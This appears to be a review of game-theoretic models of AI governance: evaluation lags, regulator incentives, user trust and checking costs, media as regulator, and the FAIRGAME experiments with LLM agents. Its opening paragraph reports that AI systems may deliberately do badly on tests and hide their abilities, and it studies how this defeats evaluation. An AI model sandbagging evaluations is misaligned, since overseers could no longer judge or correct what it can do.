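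A harder problem is that AI systems may deliberately do badly on tests, as Apollo Research had already observed in its experiments. The model can represent this only as lower sensitivity, which more testing would make up for. But the formula also assumes that the result of one test gives no information about the next. A system that recognises tests and hides its abilities may fail all of them for the same reason, and more tests of the same kind would then help much less than the formula implies.

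Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, based his model partly on real data. He used METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, judged by how long it takes a person, and assumed that this length would keep doubling about every seven months until 2030. He also found that doubling a task's length roughly doubled the cost of testing a system on it. He then simulated testers who run short of money and drop the hardest tasks first, and asked when they would notice that systems could complete tasks that take a person about two weeks.

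The answer depended on how they scored the tests. When they added up the share of tasks solved, giving harder tasks more weight, detection came late or not at all unless the budget was nearly complete. Fitting a curve of success rate against task length worked well even on much smaller budgets, because testers could estimate performance on long tasks from shorter ones. Bova recommends using this method more widely, which requires testers to measure how difficult each task is.

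## What do the later models say about users, the media and AI agents?

Unlike *Both eyes open*, the later models include people who use AI systems. These users can refuse a product they don't trust, which puts pressure on companies and regulators. In these models the pressure works when users can easily find out who is behaving well, but it tends to weaken once everyone behaves well, because users then stop checking.

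### Users who judge the regulator

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model users, AI companies (called "creators") and regulators. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system. A company can pay extra to develop safely, and a regulator can pay extra to enforce the rules properly. *Applied Mathematics and Computation* published the paper in 2026. Di Stefano is fourth of eleven authors, listed alphabetically.

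Regulators earn money when people use AI, for instance through a tax on sales. In the basic version they earn it whether or not they enforce anything. The gain from enforcing, compared with cutting corners, is

−*c*ᵣ − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

where *c*ᵣ is the cost of enforcement, *x* the share of users who adopt, *y* the share of companies that are safe, and *v* the cost of punishing an unsafe company. Neither term can be positive, so a regulator always does better by cutting corners. If *c*ᵣ and *v* are both 0.5, everyone adopts and half the companies are unsafe, enforcing leaves a regulator 0.75 worse off. Heavier fines for companies make no difference, because they do not change what the regulator earns.

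One remedy is for the government to pay a reward *b* for each unsafe company caught. The gain from enforcing becomes

−*c*ᵣ + *x*(1 − *y*)(*b* − *v*)

This has the same weakness as the bounties in *Both eyes open*, because 1 − *y* shrinks towards zero as companies become safe. If *c*ᵣ is 0.5, *b* − *v* is 1.5 and everyone adopts, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of companies are unsafe. Alalawi and colleagues found that the population could then cycle, as enforcement made companies safe, regulators stopped enforcing, and unsafe companies came back. These cycles arose when even unsafe AI was of some use to users. When unsafe AI did users net harm, simulated users refused AI at every level of reward the researchers tried.

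The other remedy relies on users who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that cuts corners now loses its income from adoption, *f*, and the gain from enforcing is

−*c*ᵣ + *fx* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*b* − *v*)

The new term, *fx*, does not shrink as companies become safe. With *f* at 4 and *c*ᵣ at 0.5, enforcing is still worth 3.5 when every user adopts and every company is safe. The term works much like a vigilant incentive, except that users, rather than the government, withdraw the money.

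Such users can also start this process. When no regulator enforces the rules, they never adopt AI, so they earn exactly as much as people who always refuse it, and their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, regulators gain by enforcing the rules, and companies then gain by complying. In the simulations with cheap enforcement, this led to safe and widely used AI even when unsafe AI was harmful.

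It fails when enforcement costs 5, which is more than the income that enforcement protects. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, discerning users can then leave themselves worse off by waiting for a well-regulated product that rarely arrives. Alalawi and colleagues therefore want governments to build their own capacity to test AI, subsidise promising evaluators and register AI models, so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system.

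The model assumes that users can see a regulator's reputation for free and that this reputation is accurate. A later paper drops the first assumption, so users must pay to check a regulator's reputation.

### Trust as checking less often

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) object to treating trust and adoption as the same thing, because someone may use an AI system while verifying everything it produces. In their model, trusting a system means checking it less often. Di Stefano is 22nd of 24 authors and is joint last author with Simon Powers and Han.

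One user deals with one company for ten rounds. The company is either always safe or always unsafe, and the user follows one of five strategies. The table shows the user's average payoff per round if checking subtracts 0.5, safe AI adds 4 and unsafe AI subtracts 0.8.

| Strategy | What the user does | Safe company | Unsafe company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always adopt** | Never checks | 4 | −0.8 |
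| **Never adopt** | Never checks | 0 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | Adopts at first and checks every round, then adopts only if the company was safe last time | 3.5 | −0.58 |
| **Learn to trust** | Plays tit-for-tat until three safe rounds in a row, then always adopts and checks a quarter of the time | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| **Learn to distrust** | Plays tit-for-tat until three unsafe rounds in a row, then refuses and checks a quarter of the time | 3.5 | −0.32 |

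(The paper labels the last two TUA and DtG. A user who catches the company behaving differently goes back to tit-for-tat.)

A safe company earns 3.5 per round from each user who adopts. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe company earns 3.9 from a user who always adopts but only 0.39 from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. If nobody refuses AI outright, being unsafe is more profitable only when more than about 89% of users adopt without checking, so a small minority who check can protect everyone else.

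Bashir and colleagues find three possible stable long-run outcomes. In the first, companies are unsafe and nobody adopts their AI, which is stable whenever unsafe AI does net harm. In the second, everyone adopts unsafe AI, which is stable if it is still useful and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. In the third, everyone adopts safe AI, which is stable only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety. Once nobody checks whether companies are safe, a company that becomes unsafe keeps all its customers, so only the penalty can make the change unprofitable.

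The first and third outcomes can be stable under the same conditions. A heavy penalty may therefore fail to get people to use AI in a population where nobody does. The strategies for learning to trust or distrust affect which stable outcome the population reaches and how fast, but they do not add a new one.

### What happens when checking gets expensive

To see the effect of checking costs, Bashir and colleagues set the penalty at 0.1 and the cost of safety at 0.5. This penalty was too weak to make companies act safely, so safe behaviour depended on users checking.

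When the cost of checking was low, most users came to use the "learn to distrust" strategy and companies became safe. At a cost of 0.5, behaviour cycled. Users stopped checking when companies were safe, companies took advantage by acting unsafely, and more watchful users spread again. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted AI without checking. Companies became unsafe, users gave up on AI, and neither safety nor adoption recovered.

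This follows from the payoffs, because at a checking cost of 0.1, a user who is learning to trust would do better to stop checking entirely only if more than about 93% of companies are safe. At 0.5, that threshold falls to 48%. At 1, the cost of checking exceeds the harm it prevents, so the user does better to adopt without checking even if every company is unsafe.

Simulations with 100 users and 100 companies gave similar results. The two learning strategies dominated only up to a checking cost of about 0.2. At costs of 0.5 and 1, most users either always adopted or never adopted, depending on the penalty.

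Simulated companies stayed safe at higher checking costs when they and the simulated users learned from their own trial and error instead of copying others. Most companies stayed safe at a checking cost of 1, and safety collapsed only at 2. These learners tried a random strategy 1% of the time, which helped to keep some checkers in the population. When they experimented 10% of the time, 56% of companies were still safe at a cost of 2. When they learned faster and experimented less, safety collapsed at a cost of 1.

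Bashir and colleagues recommend making AI easier to check, through standard documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations. Their model supports this, especially where penalties are weak. They also conclude that regulation alone cannot prevent a drift towards unsafe or little-used AI, but this fits their results less well. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, universal adoption of safe AI is stable even when nobody checks, although a population that starts out distrustful may never reach that state.

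The penalty is also unrealistically reliable, because it falls on every unsafe product that anyone adopts. The paper has no regulator who might miss unsafe products or skimp on checks, which was the difficulty in the earlier models. If only one in five of those products drew a penalty, the penalty would have to be more than five times the cost of safety.

A bigger gap is that companies cannot change their behaviour during the ten rounds. A real company could behave well until its users relaxed and then cut corners. In the model, learning to trust never leaves a user worse off than tit-for-tat does, so the model omits the main danger of trusting someone. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a few strategies and left out incidents that the public only partly sees, as well as differences between users.

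### The Teesside workshop of March 2025

Much of this group's work on users and the media comes from AI Governance Modelling, a workshop held at Teesside from 10 to 12 March 2025. Teesside University lists 18 participants, including Di Stefano, Han and Bova. They met to design models of AI governance and simulate them with large language models. The university also lists three resulting papers, each with 18 authors. Di Stefano is seventh in the alphabetical author list of *Media and responsible AI governance*, ninth in the partly alphabetical list of *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, and 17th on *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, where he and Han are equal last authors.

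The first two papers are about whether the media could do some of a regulator's job. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) leave out regulators and let users pay for a news source that judges companies correctly 90% of the time. This often kept AI safe, but in cycles, because users stopped paying for news once companies behaved. Of the starting points tried, 39% led to unsafe AI that nobody used. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) include regulators as well as the media, in a paper that *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* put online in April 2026. They find that reliable reporting on companies can largely replace regulation, while reporting on regulators makes regulation more important. In both cases the media need enough reputational reward to cover the cost of investigating. In the third paper, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents play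 the game from *Trust AI Regulation?* to see if they would behave as the mathematics predicts. When enforcement is cheap, users who judge the regulator should lead to safe AI. In single games, GPT-4o agents roughly fitted that prediction, but Mistral Large agents mostly did the opposite: users refused AI, companies were unsafe and regulators were lax. The researchers suggest that the models may have absorbed public distrust of institutions from their training data, but present this as a hypothesis to test.

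### Making AI agents play games

The workshop's LLM experiments used FAIRGAME, software that later won the ECAI award. Di Stefano is third of its six authors, who are not listed alphabetically. A researcher sets the payoffs, the number of rounds and, optionally, a personality for each agent. In every round, the software gives each agent the rules and the history of play, prompts it to choose option A or B, and records the result.

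In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large between 10 and 15 February 2025. Agents played ten-round games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, making 72,000 decisions in total. The games were three versions of the prisoner's dilemma and one coordination game, in which the players prefer different outcomes but both lose if they fail to agree. All four models are now old, so their scores are not a guide to current systems.

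In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents mostly defected, as theory predicts, but the results varied with language and personality. GPT-4o and Claude tended to cooperate more in English. Agents told to be selfish exploited those told to be cooperative. In the coordination game, Claude agents agreed almost every time by the last round, while Llama agents still mostly failed to.

Agents also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew how many rounds there would be. Standard theory predicts the reverse, because nobody can retaliate after a known last round. Players should therefore defect in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the agents were planning with the end in mind.

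Some of the differences between languages may come from faulty prompts. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, report that FAIRGAME's Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. An agent that followed this literally might try to collect penalties. The English prompt printed in the workshop's media paper describes lax regulators and hasty developers before careful ones, but makes option A the careful choice. The prompt doesn't state this, so an agent has to work it out from the payoffs.

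It is also hard to say why an agent cooperates. Buscemi and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with starvation in place of numerical penalties. Cooperation remained high, but the models recognised the game when asked. They may have been inclined to cooperate, or repeating material about the game from their training data. In another test, an agent named Adolf Hitler always betrayed its partner and one named Mahatma Gandhi always cooperated, so the payoffs alone did not determine the models' choices.

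### Follow-up studies

Di Stefano and the same five co-authors wrote a follow-up comparing games where agents can message each other with games where they cannot. Han and Alessio Buscemi, FAIRGAME's first author, wrote two other follow-ups with researchers in Vietnam, without Di Stefano.

One of these, the payoff-scaling study by Han, Huynh and colleagues, covers five newer models and 200,000 decisions. The researchers multiplied every penalty in the prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. Like a change of currency, this should not in theory affect anyone's choices. But cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated *more* if told to be selfish than if told to be cooperative. Han and colleagues conclude that a cooperation rate is not a fixed trait of a model. This also limits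 what we can infer from the original FAIRGAME scores, even about the models tested.

The other, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), uses a method from a 2023 paper whose first author is Di Stefano. The method is to generate artificial games from known strategies, such as "always defect" and tit-for-tat, add occasional random mistakes, and train a machine-learning system to recognise which strategy produced each game. Huynh and colleagues applied it to LLM agents and found that the language of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

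Ten rounds are often too few to identify a strategy. If two agents cooperate throughout, each could be following tit-for-tat or a rule of always cooperating, since both would produce the same moves. In the payoff-scaling study, Han and colleagues therefore report only which strategy an agent's play most resembles.
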